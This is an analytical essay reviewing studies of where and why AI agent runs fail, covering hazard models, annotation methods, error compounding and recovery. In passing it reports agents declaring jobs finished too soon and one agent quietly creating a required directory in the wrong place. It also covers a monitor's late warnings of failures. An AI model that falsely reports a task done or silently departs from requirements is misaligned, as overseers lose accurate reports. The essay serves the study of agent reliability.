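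In the web version of his half-life essay, Ord argues that if the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, the hazard must have fallen by that factor at all times. This is true for a constant hazard but not in general. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, all the horizons double when the hazard falls by 34 percent at all times. On METR's curve, the size of the fall depends on the time t. With β = 1, the hazard equals 1/(h + t), so if the horizon h doubles from one hour to two, the hazard falls by 48 percent at six minutes, by a third at one hour and by only 8 percent at ten hours.

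A mixture of tasks can produce exactly this pattern, which looks like improvement mainly at the start of tasks, even if the hazard falls by the same proportion throughout every task. METR's curve with β = 1 arises if each task has its own constant hazard and these hazards follow an exponential distribution across tasks, with many low values and a few high ones. Halving the hazard on every task doubles the horizon. But the combined hazard falls much less at ten hours than at six minutes, because the improved agent survives more of the hard tasks, which then make up a larger share of the runs still going.

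So we can't tell from the shape of the combined hazard whether improvement was even. But the growth in horizons rules out one version of the claim that training mainly removes early errors. If each task has a constant hazard and training removed only the errors in the first 30 minutes, every horizon would grow by 30 minutes. A model with an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of an hour would go to 45 and 90 minutes. METR's horizons have instead multiplied, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so the improvement can't be confined to the first few minutes of a task.

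But "early" could also mean the first part of a task of any length. An agent that stopped making errors in the first half of every task but stayed as unreliable in the second half would double all its horizons. An agent that halved its hazard throughout would also double them, and METR's pass rates would be the same for both agents.

Even if the pass rates could separate these cases, they would not isolate the effect of training. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from different companies and differ in much besides training, and METR chooses a scaffold to suit each model. A stable shape across such different systems suggests uniform improvement, but it cannot replace a comparison of one agent before and after training.

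## Where real runs first go wrong

METR's pass rates don't show where a failed run went wrong. To find that out, somebody has to read the run. Three studies published between July and November 2026 did this for hundreds of failed runs. In terminal tasks and in teams of cooperating agents, the typical error came within the first third of the run. In the terminal tasks, an agent that was equally reliable at every step would have produced much the same timing, so the early errors there are little evidence that agents are weakest at the start. In software repair, the typical first error came after the middle of the run.

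### How early the errors come

Zhao and colleagues used Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands in a Linux terminal. Its tests check only the final state of the machine, not the steps the agent took. The team combined seven models with three agent frameworks and kept the 89 tasks for which nearly all 21 combinations had produced a complete run. This left 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the runs, and two people read each failed run in full and decided the final labels.

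Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps. The means are higher, at 11.9 steps for the error and 42 for the run, because some runs go wrong late or continue for a very long time. The agent usually had little time to repair the damage. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was a single step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten. (The median error and the median lock-in, at steps 7 and 12, are five steps apart because a difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.)

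False premises were the most common cause, accounting for 31 percent of decisive errors. In these cases, the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or the machine. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared directory and got the message "sudo: not found", which means only that a program for running commands as administrator isn't installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create it where the task required, and created the directory elsewhere. Such assumptions tend to come up early, since an agent has to decide at the start what kind of machine it is using.

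Rahman and colleagues covered more kinds of work in their 2,518 runs: 1,851 on terminal tasks, 565 on software repair and 102 on bioinformatics, where the agent answers questions by analysing real biological data. Two people independently marked the first error in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. In the benchmark the team built from these runs, the median first error came at step 7 in terminal tasks, where the median run had 24 steps, and at step 14 in software repair, where it had 23. In both kinds of task, the position of the first error varies so much that always guessing the same step would rarely find it.

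These medians leave out 588 gradual failures with no identifiable first error. They make up half of the failed runs in software repair, 43 percent in terminal tasks and 28 percent in bioinformatics. If training mainly removed errors that are easy to identify, a larger share of the remaining failures would be gradual, and a comparison of first errors would not show this change.

The earliest errors appear in Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. Claude, a language model, read each run and recorded where the failure began. In the 88 runs from Zhang and colleagues' collection, the median starting point was 18 percent of the way through. In 37 runs, Claude placed the start before the step that human annotators had labelled as decisive, by a median of three steps.

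The identified faults come early partly because the rule requires annotators to name the earliest contributing fault. The runs were also short. In 59 of the 88, a manager program had assembled a group of agents for the question, and the median run of this type lasted nine steps, so 18 percent of the way through is about the second step. In 13 of the 95 runs, the fault occurred before any real work began, usually because the manager had given its team a garbled version of the question or a different question.

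### Shared runs and missing runs

Both teams that studied terminal tasks found a median at step 7, but their studies are not independent because both reused runs from the same collection. For *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran five models on terminal and software tasks, labelled the steps and published the results. Zhao and colleagues took 71.4 percent of their runs, or five sevenths, from this collection. They tested the same five models plus Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2, so probably only the runs for those two are new. All of Rahman and colleagues' terminal runs also come from the same five models.

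Neither team reports how many runs the two studies share. Rahman and colleagues' terminal runs use two of Zhao and colleagues' three frameworks, so at most 890 runs (89 tasks, five models and two frameworks) can appear in both, which would be about half of Zhao and colleagues' data. The labels are connected too. Rahman and colleagues checked theirs against the labels published with the collection, and Han Li, the first author of *CodeTracer*, shares first authorship of Zhao and colleagues' paper. The matching medians are better understood as two analyses of partly the same runs than as a replication.

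The shared collection also lacks many of the runs most likely to contain late failures. Li and colleagues removed 1,425 of their 7,936 runs because they had timed out. Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 of a possible 5,040 runs that had ended abnormally or never finished. They attribute most of these losses to technical problems and acknowledge that dropping timed-out runs may introduce bias. Wang and colleagues left out their seven longest records because nobody could read them in one pass. An agent that ran out of time 90 steps into a sound plan would be a clear case of late failure, but none of the three studies could reliably count it.

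The collection also lacks correct runs of fewer than ten steps, which Li and colleagues discarded because they reveal little about failure. Easy tasks are therefore probably underrepresented, and the agents look somewhat less reliable than they were.

### Timing with a constant hazard

"Failures start early" can mean that most failed runs go wrong in their early steps, or that an early step is riskier than a late one. The terminal data support the first meaning, but an early median can't establish the second, that the hazard is higher at early steps.

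If the hazard h is constant and runs have no length limit, the mean position of the first error is 1/h. A mean of 11.9 steps corresponds to a hazard of 8.4 percent, which would put the median first error at step 8. Zhao and colleagues observed a median of 7. The table gives the same calculation for the three kinds of task that Rahman and colleagues labelled.

| Runs | Mean step of the error | Median expected from a constant hazard | Median observed |
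|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks, decisive error (1,184 runs) | 11.9 | 8 | 7 |
| Terminal tasks, first error (541 runs) | 12.4 | 9 | 7 |
| Software repair, first error (306 runs) | 17.8 | 12 | 14 |
| Bioinformatics, first error (38 runs) | 6.6 | 5 | 2.5 |

In terminal tasks, the observed medians are only one or two steps earlier than a constant hazard would produce. The bioinformatics errors are earlier than expected, but there are too few runs to support a strong conclusion.

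This calculation is crude because it leaves out successful runs, whose steps were also at risk of an error. Zhao and colleagues' totals allow a rough estimate that includes them. Their failed runs took about 14,100 steps up to the decisive error (1,184 runs averaging 11.9 steps each). The whole data set has a little over 63,000 steps. Failed runs account for about 49,700 of these, which leaves roughly 13,300 for the 610 successful runs, or about 22 each. Dividing 1,184 errors by the 27,400 steps at risk gives a hazard of about 4.3 percent per step.

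If every task took 22 steps and the hazard was 4.3 percent at each step, 62 percent of runs would fail, with a median decisive error at step 9. In the real data, 66 percent failed and the median was step 7. A mix of easy and hard tasks would make errors come slightly earlier, even if the hazard were constant within each task.

This doesn't prove that the hazard was constant, because it could average 4.3 percent and still be high at the start and low at the end, or dip in the middle. Zhao and colleagues have released their labelled runs, so anyone could count the runs still at risk at each step and compare the hazards within each task. Until someone does, the early median is compatible with agents that are no more likely to go wrong at the start of a task than at the end.

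The relative position of the error is an even weaker guide, because failed runs continue long after they have gone wrong and the result depends on which run length is the denominator. In Zhao and colleagues' study, failed runs went on for an average of 30 steps after the decisive error. The average error comes 28 percent of the way through when measured against the average failed run of 42 steps, and 54 percent when measured against the average successful run of 22 steps. The second comparison isn't fair either, since the successful runs presumably include more of the short and easy tasks.

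The end of a run may not depend on the agent. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 hand-built multi-agent runs in Zhang and colleagues' collection had crashed because the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, human annotators attributed the failure to an agent other than the coordinator. A crash also shortens the run, so the same error appears proportionally later in the run than it would have if the agents had continued.

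### Why software repair is different

Rahman and colleagues' software runs with an error averaged 27.8 steps, and the first error came at step 17.8 on average. If every step carried the same risk of a first error, that average should be no later than the midpoint, about step 14. Either later steps were riskier, or the agents stopped soon after going wrong.

Both are probably true because Rahman and colleagues count only commitments as errors, which rules out steps like reading a file. An agent repairing a bug typically spends its first steps finding the relevant code, and can make few countable errors until it starts to edit. After a wrong edit, it may have little left to do except run tests and submit. Agents on terminal tasks are more likely to start installing programs and creating files at once, so they can make a countable error at step 2.

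Li and colleagues' labels fit this explanation. They assigned each step to a phase of the work and found that mistakes about the environment and required software packages were concentrated in the early phases. In the later phases, when the agent was changing and checking code, the main mistakes were edits in the wrong place and wrong theories about the bug. The hazard at a given step number may therefore reflect what agents usually do at that point in a task more than how long they have been working.

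The software figures need some caution because Rahman and colleagues list 600 software runs in their benchmark but only 565 in the larger collection they say they selected it from. But a modest correction would not move the average error position back to the midpoint. Failures tend to start early in the terminal tasks but not in software repair, so the timing reported by a study that pools the two depends on how many runs of each kind it contains.

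This also complicates comparisons of an agent before and after training. If training makes the agent read more code before it edits anything, its first errors will move to later steps, even if it is just as likely as before to get an edit wrong.

### Different errors in longer tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, deliberately lengthened tasks instead of sorting finished runs by length. In their benchmark, HORIZON, a task's length is the fewest effective actions that would complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars has a length of eight, however many actions an agent takes.

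They lengthened tasks either by inserting necessary steps, such as an extra permission check before changing a file, or by joining several separate tasks into one. They then collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot.

As subtasks were added, success tended to hold steady or decline gradually at first and then drop sharply. Under a constant hazard, each added step would reduce success by less than the one before, so the largest losses would come first. The sharp drop could therefore mean that the hazard rises during a run. But the plots show success against the number of subtasks, and some subtasks can add more steps than others. Longer tasks may also have been harder at every step. The point at which success dropped also varied widely. For agents on websites, success collapsed after very small extensions,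 while agents working with databases and operating systems kept moderate success for longer.

Wang, Bai and colleagues also sorted the failures into seven types, three of which they consider rare in short tasks. In the first, the agent stops following a constraint that is still in its context, as when a shopping agent filters for new products and, many pages later, puts a refurbished one in the basket. In the second, the agent builds on its own earlier mistake. For example, an analyst agent fails to exclude deleted records from a table and bases every later result on it. In the third, the agent loses information that no longer fits in its context, such as the numbers at the top of a long web page.

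The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. Their main chart compares failure types across the four domains but combines tasks of all lengths, so it cannot show whether the types change with length. A language model classified the failures, and the researchers checked its labels against one human annotator's on 40 runs. Some of the shift would also follow from the definitions, since an agent cannot overflow its context in a four-step task or build on an earlier mistake at step 1.

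Rahman and colleagues compare the stages of a run more directly, sorting all mistakes in failed runs by the third of the run in which they occur. Mistakes about tools and the environment, such as assuming that a program is installed, fall from 14 percent of mistakes in the first third to about 3 percent in the last. Stopping wrongly (about 6 percent) and checking the work badly (about 4 percent) appear almost only in the last third. Wrong actions and faulty reasoning make up most mistakes in every third, and their shares change much less.

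These are shares of all mistakes, including the many that follow from an earlier one, so we can learn little from them about where runs first go wrong. A type of mistake can also occur late in runs without that stage being especially risky. For example, an agent can declare a job finished too soon only when it is about to stop, so that mistake comes at the end of a run no matter how rare it is.

Training could reduce early errors more than late ones. An agent that learned during training to check which programs are installed and which directory it is working in would avoid a group of errors found mostly at the start. That habit wouldn't help it judge, 100 steps later, whether its tests cover what the user asked for. None of these studies tested whether training works this way.

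### How annotators find the wrong step

Li and colleagues' annotators worked backward from the failing test. They found the step that had produced the problem, then the earlier decision that had led to that step, and continued until they found no earlier error. They had the correct solution and could try things out in the environment. Rahman and colleagues' rule excludes hindsight, so it can place the error later than backward tracing does when a reasonable guess turned out wrong.

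For runs labelled by two people, both teams report an agreement of 0.73 on the location of the error, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues report at least 0.94 for their three moments, but their two annotators started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6. If both tended to accept the draft, they would agree even where it was wrong. When Rahman and colleagues tested the same model as a judge, it found the exact first error in only 25 percent of terminal runs and missed by nearly nine steps on average. Rahman and colleagues asked for the first error and Zhao and colleagues for the decisive one, so the test doesn't show that the drafts were equally poor. Still, the quality of Zhao and colleagues' timing depends on how thoroughly people corrected the drafts, and high agreement doesn't show how thorough they were.

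Replacing a step and running the rest of the task again, as in *AgenTracer*, avoids relying on hindsight. But it is biased towards blaming early steps for the failure unless researchers correct for lucky second attempts, as in *ReplayRCA*. An agent that restarts from step 3 gets a fresh attempt at almost the whole task and may succeed for reasons unrelated to the replaced step, while one that restarts from step 80 has far fewer chances to do something differently.

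Both methods are expensive. A language model can read the runs instead, but it usually misses the exact first error in long tasks. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on the runs that their annotators had labelled. The best scores on the long tasks were 26.8 percent in software repair, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32.3 percent in terminal tasks, by GPT-5.5. On the short bioinformatics runs, GPT-5.5 reached 63.2 percent. Wrong answers were often close to the first error. If an answer within three steps counts as correct, GPT-5.5's score in software repair rises from 22 to 49 percent.

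In *TrajAudit*, a 2026 study by Wang, Xie and Huo of failed software-repair runs, when the automatic diagnosis chose the wrong step, it chose one that was too late in 81 percent of cases, and the average displacement was 14.5 steps. This direction makes sense, because error messages and failing tests come later than the assumption that caused them and are easier to notice. Errors that mostly run late matter more than errors split evenly between early and late, and a displacement this large can reverse a conclusion about timing. If a judge moved the median decisive error in Zhao and colleagues' data from step 7 to step 21 or 22 of a 27-step run, an early failure would look like a late one.

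A late bias cancels out of a before-and-after comparison only if it is the same for both versions of the agent, and there is little reason to expect that. Suppose an agent makes its first error at step 10 both before and after training. Before training, it runs its tests at step 15 and sees a failure. After training, it writes more code first and sees the failure at step 40. A judge that places the first error just before the failed test will report that it moved from step 14 to step 39, when it actually stayed at step 10. Rahman and colleagues also found that judges miss by more on the longest runs, so if training makes runs longer, the measurements can be less accurate after training than before.

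A claim that training moved errors to later steps is therefore weak if an automatic judge located the errors. It would be much stronger if people had labelled the runs by a single rule without knowing which version of the agent produced them, or if researchers had re-run both versions from the suspected steps.

### Late warnings of early errors

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect failures during a run. They cut off 600 runs, half of them failures, at various points and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify whether each had already passed lock-in, based only on the part before the cut. Its alarms were correct 82 percent of the time, but it raised one before lock-in in fewer than 9 percent of failures, and its median warning time was zero steps.

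The monitor recognized 18 percent of the runs that had passed lock-in when it was given only the task's name, and 29 percent when it was given the main requirements. The improvement was largest, from 3 to 22 percent, in runs where the agent had ignored a requirement. The requirements hardly helped when the environment had blocked the agent (38 percent without them and 42 percent with them), because repeated error messages already made the problem visible. How early a monitor detects a failure therefore depends partly on the information it is given, even though the error occurs at the same step.

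The agent's own uncertainty can signal failure just as late. Research from August 2026 on deep-research agents, which search for sources and write a report on them, found that an agent's uncertainty predicted failure only near the end of the run. This finding is about when a failure becomes predictable, which may be long after the run first goes wrong. An agent that misreads the question at step 3 may search confidently for the wrong thing for fifty steps, and become uncertain only when it tries to write an answer and finds that its sources do not address what the user asked. A company that relied on uncertainty to detect such a failure would have paid for nearly the whole run by then.

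## How one error makes the next more likely

Failed terminal runs typically continue long after their decisive error. Some later errors follow directly from that one, as when an agent saves every new file in the wrong folder. Others may occur because a language model tends to continue a text in the way it began, including its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this tendency self-conditioning and designed an experiment to isolate it.

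### The running-sum experiment

In this task, the model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model doesn't have to plan, because the rule never changes, and it needs no outside knowledge, because the dictionary stays in its context. If accuracy falls, the model must be making mistakes in carrying out the steps.

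Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and all but the two smallest got almost every first turn right. By turn 15, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. A constant error rate of about 5 percent per turn would produce that result, but accuracy on individual turns was also falling. The models could look up numbers, or add pairs of numbers, almost perfectly when that was all they had to do. The errors came from having to keep a running total and update it.

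Accuracy could have declined because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is right, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. Any further drop when more of those answers are wrong, with the length unchanged, must come from the errors.

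Accuracy fell both as the history got longer and as it contained more errors, but only the effect of length shrank in larger models. With an error-free history, larger models did better at turn 100, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were almost perfect. Yet those three models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of models' ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Because a model predicts what is likely to come next, a long list of wrong sums makes it more likely to produce another.

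Of the two effects, only context length can make the hazard rise during a run, because self-conditioning can't begin until after the first error.

The result for the largest models offers only limited reassurance about long agent tasks, because the test used little context. A hundred turns of one word and one number each probably come to a few thousand tokens, and a coding agent can add that much to its context by opening one file.

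### Models that reason before they answer

Qwen3's developers used reinforcement learning to train a mode in which the models write out their reasoning before each answer. Self-conditioning disappeared in this mode. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to produce more text like what came before. The second is that the reasoning from earlier turns is deleted from the context, so the model works on each new turn more or less independently. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found it didn't refer to earlier answers.

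The experiment can't separate these explanations because the models that had the training also had their old reasoning deleted. Separating them would require testing a model with this training while keeping its old reasoning in the context, and a model without the training while deleting its old reasoning. The researchers tried the second test on models prompted to reason step by step, but without the old reasoning in view, those models stopped reasoning and gave only answers. When the researchers kept the reasoning in the history and planted errors in it, Gemma3 models did self-condition. But Gemma3 differs from Qwen3 in more than its training, so this result doesn't separate the explanations either.

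The task also makes errors unusually easy to recover from, because every word stays in the context and a model can ignore its earlier totals and add up the whole list again. More reasoning can't restore a file that an agent deleted forty steps ago, so the Qwen3 models' immunity to earlier errors may not carry over to work that leaves lasting effects.

Reasoning models can also be misled by mistakes in their own reasoning. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined four reasoning models on mathematics problems. In 89 percent of their reasoning errors, the model had committed to something wrong early on and failed to undo it, often despite later attempts to check its work. This gives some reason to doubt that training alone explains the Qwen3 result, and it is consistent with the idea that deleting old reasoning helps. But the evidence is weak, because a wrong premise in mathematics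 leads to wrong conclusions whether or not the model tends to imitate its own errors.

Two simpler remedies had mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context, a Gemma3 model stayed accurate for longer, and keeping fewer turns helped more. Dropping old turns works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total, and it shortens the context as well as removing errors. They also told models to check the previous total before each turn. This helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text used up its context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks.

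### Evidence from agents that use tools

Self-conditioning has much less support in real agent work. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, point out that the evidence for it comes from rewritten histories, without an environment for the agent to act in. Sinha and colleagues did review annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20 percent of them on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld. But they searched for descriptions of agents that repeated their mistakes, and an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as having no other approach to try.

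The closest thing to a replication is *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which tracked whether each of an agent's tool calls stayed on the "canonical" path through a task. After an off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path too, and the effect was stronger in failed runs. Leaving the path isn't necessarily an error, though, and an agent that takes a detour may need several more off-path calls to complete it.

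*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reports a more controlled test on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan put a failed tool call and its error message into the context and measured how likely the model was to make the same call again. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6 percent before the attempt to 54 percent after it. Most of the effect remained when he replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and 83 percent of it came from having the text of the call in the context, whatever the message said. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 percent of the effect.

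This is good evidence that models copy their own failed actions, at least when the models are tiny by current standards. The effect got weaker as the models got larger, so it may be slight in the models that companies use as agents.

Other estimates are larger but less direct. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) estimates that an agent's error rate per step is 7.1 times as high when a failed attempt is still in its context. The paper derives this from pass rates on software tasks. If attempts were independent, 98.6 percent of tasks would have been solved within three tries, but only 81.2 percent were. However, if some tasks are much harder than others, we would expect a gap like this even without any effect from the failed attempt in context, because an agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again.

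An earlier error can also help an agent recover from a later one. After recovering from one error, agents in *When to Intervene?* (2026) recovered from 76 percent of later errors of the same type and 47.5 percent of later errors of a different type. This suggests that agents can learn from a repair that is still in their context, although the errors that recur may also be easier to fix.

### From one step to the next

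Rahman and colleagues measured the dependence between errors in 2,416 ordinary software and terminal runs, using labels for every step. In software repair, 3.0 percent of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4 percent after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. The increase was much smaller in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studied models keeping track of a changing state in their written reasoning. Those models had an error rate of 3.1 percent after a correct step and 8.9 percent after a wrong one.

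With rates like these, it is tempting to think that errors must snowball until nearly every step is wrong. A simple model shows that they don't. Suppose that the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was right. Let a be the chance of an error after a correct step and b the chance after a wrong one. If a share w of runs are wrong at one step, the share that are wrong at the next is

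w′ = a(1 − w) + bw

This settles down when the number of runs going wrong equals the number coming right again, which happens at

w = a / (a + 1 − b)

For software repair, the long-run share of wrong steps is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596), or 4.8 percent. For terminal tasks, it is 0.053 / (0.053 + 0.419), or 11.2 percent. The error rate approaches its long-run share quickly because streaks of wrong steps are short, averaging 1.7 steps in software repair and 2.4 in terminal tasks. The remaining gap is multiplied by b − a at each step, so a terminal agent that starts with a 5.3 percent error rate reaches 10.8 percent by step 5.

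The actual shares of wrong steps in these runs are 4.3 and 10.9 percent. This result is only weak evidence for the model, because almost any set of runs would pass this test. A run can only enter a streak of errors about as often as it leaves one, so the average rates have to be roughly consistent with each other.

Counting the runs with no errors is a better test of the constant-risk model, and the model predicts that count badly. Terminal runs averaged 31 steps. If each step up to the first error carried a 5.3 percent risk, fewer than a fifth of 31-step runs would have no errors. In the data, 55 percent of terminal runs have none. Differences in run length explain part of the gap but probably not all of it, so some runs must be much more error-prone than others.

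That matters because mixing easy and hard runs can make it look as if one error causes the next when it doesn't. Suppose that nine runs in ten have a 5 percent error rate at every step, the tenth has a 60 percent error rate, and no error affects any other. Across all runs, the next step is wrong 7.5 percent of the time after a correct step and 36 percent of the time after a wrong one, because a wrong step is more likely to come from a hard run. Rahman and colleagues pooled their runs within each kind of work, so this mixing probably explains some of their eleven- to fourteenfold jump.

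Labelling may account for more of it. Under Rahman and colleagues' definition, an annotator could mark every step of a doomed plan as wrong, even if the agent carries it out competently, because each step leads further from a solution. Writing five web pages in the wrong folder could then count as five errors or as one. The annotators can't have done this every time, because most failed runs ended on a step they labelled correct. But the 58.1 percent figure for terminal tasks doesn't mean the agent's judgement has become that much worse.

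### What carries an error forward

Rahman and colleagues found that failed runs had more wrong steps in the middle third than in the first, and still more in the last. The two-state model can't produce this pattern, since its error rate levels off after a few steps. Either late steps are harder, or early errors have effects that last much longer than one step.

Self-conditioning could make each error raise the chance of another, because a wrong answer stays in the context until the harness removes it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula for this effect when it is permanent. If the error rate with a clean history is q, and each earlier error adds c to it, the error rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t − 1). With q at 1 percent and c at 2 percentage points, the rate reaches 2.6 percent at step 50 and 7.1 percent at step 100. The paper offers this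 only as an illustration and does not estimate q or c from data.

If agents made new errors mainly because past errors were still in their context, deleting that text should help. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), giving stuck coding agents a fresh context changed how they failed, but they succeeded at most once in 20 attempts with or without it. That is too few attempts to rule out a modest benefit. Gumaan found that deleting a failed call and trying again made his small models repeat the call more often than any other method he tested. A model that always picks its most likely action will repeat that action when given the same context.

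An error may also lead to later ones through the state it leaves in the environment, rather than through the text in the agent's history. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this with agents that had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, one entry at a time. They had another model take over 319 runs just after an agent had saved a wrong entry. With the history unchanged, the new model got 50 percent of the next few unfinished entries right. When the researchers edited the history to show the agent saving the correct entry, but left the wrong one in the grid, the share fell to 44 percent, which suggests that seeing the error was not the main problem. When they left the error in view and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value, the share rose to 66 percent, compared with 51 percent for a note with no useful content.

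Some of this is unsurprising, since the helpful note gave away an answer and about three quarters of its benefit came from the entry it named. Most continuations also used up their allotted steps, which may have affected the size of the differences. Still, the experiment shows why cleaning the history helps with a running sum and can backfire elsewhere. An error in the running sum exists only in the history, so correcting the text fixes it completely, whereas cleaning the meal plan's history hides a mistake that the agent still has to fix.

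An agent can keep a false belief even when nothing in its environment has been damaged. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate their 95 failures, and traced 71 of them to a fault in what the agents were working from, such as a goal, a plan or a supposed fact. In 72 percent of the failed runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on that evidence.

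### Fresh errors and inherited ones

Rahman and colleagues also had a language model sort the errors in failed runs into fresh errors, which the agent introduced, and inherited errors, which followed from an earlier mistake. Fresh errors made up 58 percent of errors in the first third of the run, 46 percent in the middle third and 39 percent in the last, so most of the late errors were inherited.

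The share of fresh errors falls partly by definition, since the first error in a run can't be inherited and later ones can. The sorting is also uncertain, because two language models agreed only moderately on which errors were fresh (0.64, compared with 0.73 on the same scale for human annotators locating the first error). And agents may make as many fresh errors late in a run as early on, even though the share falls. If the last third of a run contains one and a half times as many errors as the first third, the number of fresh errors is about the same in both.

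A small change to the two-state model shows how inherited errors can make an agent look as if it gets worse over time. In the changed model, the agent has a 2 percent chance of error at each step until its first error. That error does lasting damage, so every later step has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. The table compares this agent with the two-state model.

| Share of runs that are wrong at this step | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
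|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state model, software repair | 3.0% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Two-state model, terminal tasks | 5.3% | 10.8% | 11.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Lasting damage | 2.0% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 19.6% | 26.2% |

The third agent's error rate rises thirteenfold over 100 steps, although its chance of making a first error is the same at every step. The rate rises only because more runs already contain an error by the later steps.

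Now suppose that training removes every error from this agent's first 25 steps and changes nothing else. Its error rate at step 50 falls from 19.6 to 12.8 percent because fewer runs are damaged by the time they get there. At that step, the agent still has a 2 percent chance of an error if the run is undamaged and a 30 percent chance if it is damaged. A drop in the late error rate after training is therefore evidence of better late-step skill only if it also appears among runs that reached those steps without an earlier error.

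## Whether agents recover, and what failed recovery does to late steps

An error doesn't end a run if the agent repairs it. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs each error with probability r. The fatal hazard, meaning the chance that a step brings an error the agent never repairs, is then

h = e(1 − r)

and the agent completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

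If an agent makes an error on 5 percent of steps and repairs 70 percent of those errors, its fatal hazard is 1.5 percent per step and it completes 47 percent of 50-step tasks. Either halving the error rate or raising the repair rate to 85 percent halves the fatal hazard and raises success to 69 percent.

Either improvement gives the same pass rate, but they change the number of steps spent on repairs differently. If every repair takes five extra steps, the original agent spends about 9 steps of a successful run on repairs. The agent that makes fewer errors spends about 4, and the agent that repairs better spends about 11, because it now recovers from errors that used to end its runs. The better repairer still makes an error at one step in twenty, so counting only wrong steps would not show that it had improved.

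### How often agents repair an error

In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71 percent of successful terminal runs had overcome an error. Successful runs averaged about 22 steps, so the agents must have made and repaired an error at roughly 5.5 percent of steps. The fatal hazard estimated earlier from the same data was about 4.3 percent per step. Together, these rates imply that the agents went wrong at nearly one step in ten and repaired a little over half of their errors. This estimate is crude because it treats all tasks as equally hard.

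Rahman and colleagues, who use a stricter definition of an error, found that agents recovered less often, solving the task in 30.5 percent of the runs that contained an error. The rate was 72 percent in software repair and 19 percent in terminal tasks, and the average is low mainly because about three quarters of the runs with errors were terminal tasks.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. In software repair, tests expose mistakes and confirm fixes, so an agent can recover from an error its own reasoning missed. Terminal tasks provide less feedback of this kind.

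This is plausible, but the study didn't vary the feedback while keeping the tasks the same, and there may be another explanation. The study's counts imply that agents solved about 76 percent of software tasks in which annotators marked no error, and 72 percent of those in which they marked one. In terminal tasks, the rates were about 50 and 19 percent. Either the software agents repaired nearly all their errors, or many of the marked errors were too minor to need repair. The study counts any run that solves its task after a marked error as a recovery, so harmless errors raise the recovery rate. The researchers call their recovery results "directional" because the samples are small.

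Recovery also affects which error counts as the cause of a failure. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked every point in a failed run where the agent stopped making progress toward a correct outcome. In 44 runs by a team of agents called Magentic-One, they found 295 such points, nearly seven per run. They counted the earliest one from which the agents never recovered as the cause of the failure. In one run, an earlier set of labels had listed the cause as a mistake that the coordinating agent overcame by handing the job to a different agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. If labelers overlook a successful recovery, they will date the failure too early.

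### Noticing an error

An agent might fail to recover because it doesn't notice its error, or because it notices and can't fix it. Rahman and colleagues had language models read the agents' reasoning for any sign that they knew they had gone wrong. Software agents missed their first error in 76 percent of cases, while terminal agents usually noticed theirs. Noticing made almost no difference to recovery. In software repair, agents recovered 76 percent of the time whether they noticed or not. In terminal tasks, they recovered 18 percent of the time when they noticed and 16 percent when they didn't. (Combining the two kinds of task would make noticing look harmful, because agents notice most often in terminal tasks, where they seldom recover anyway.)

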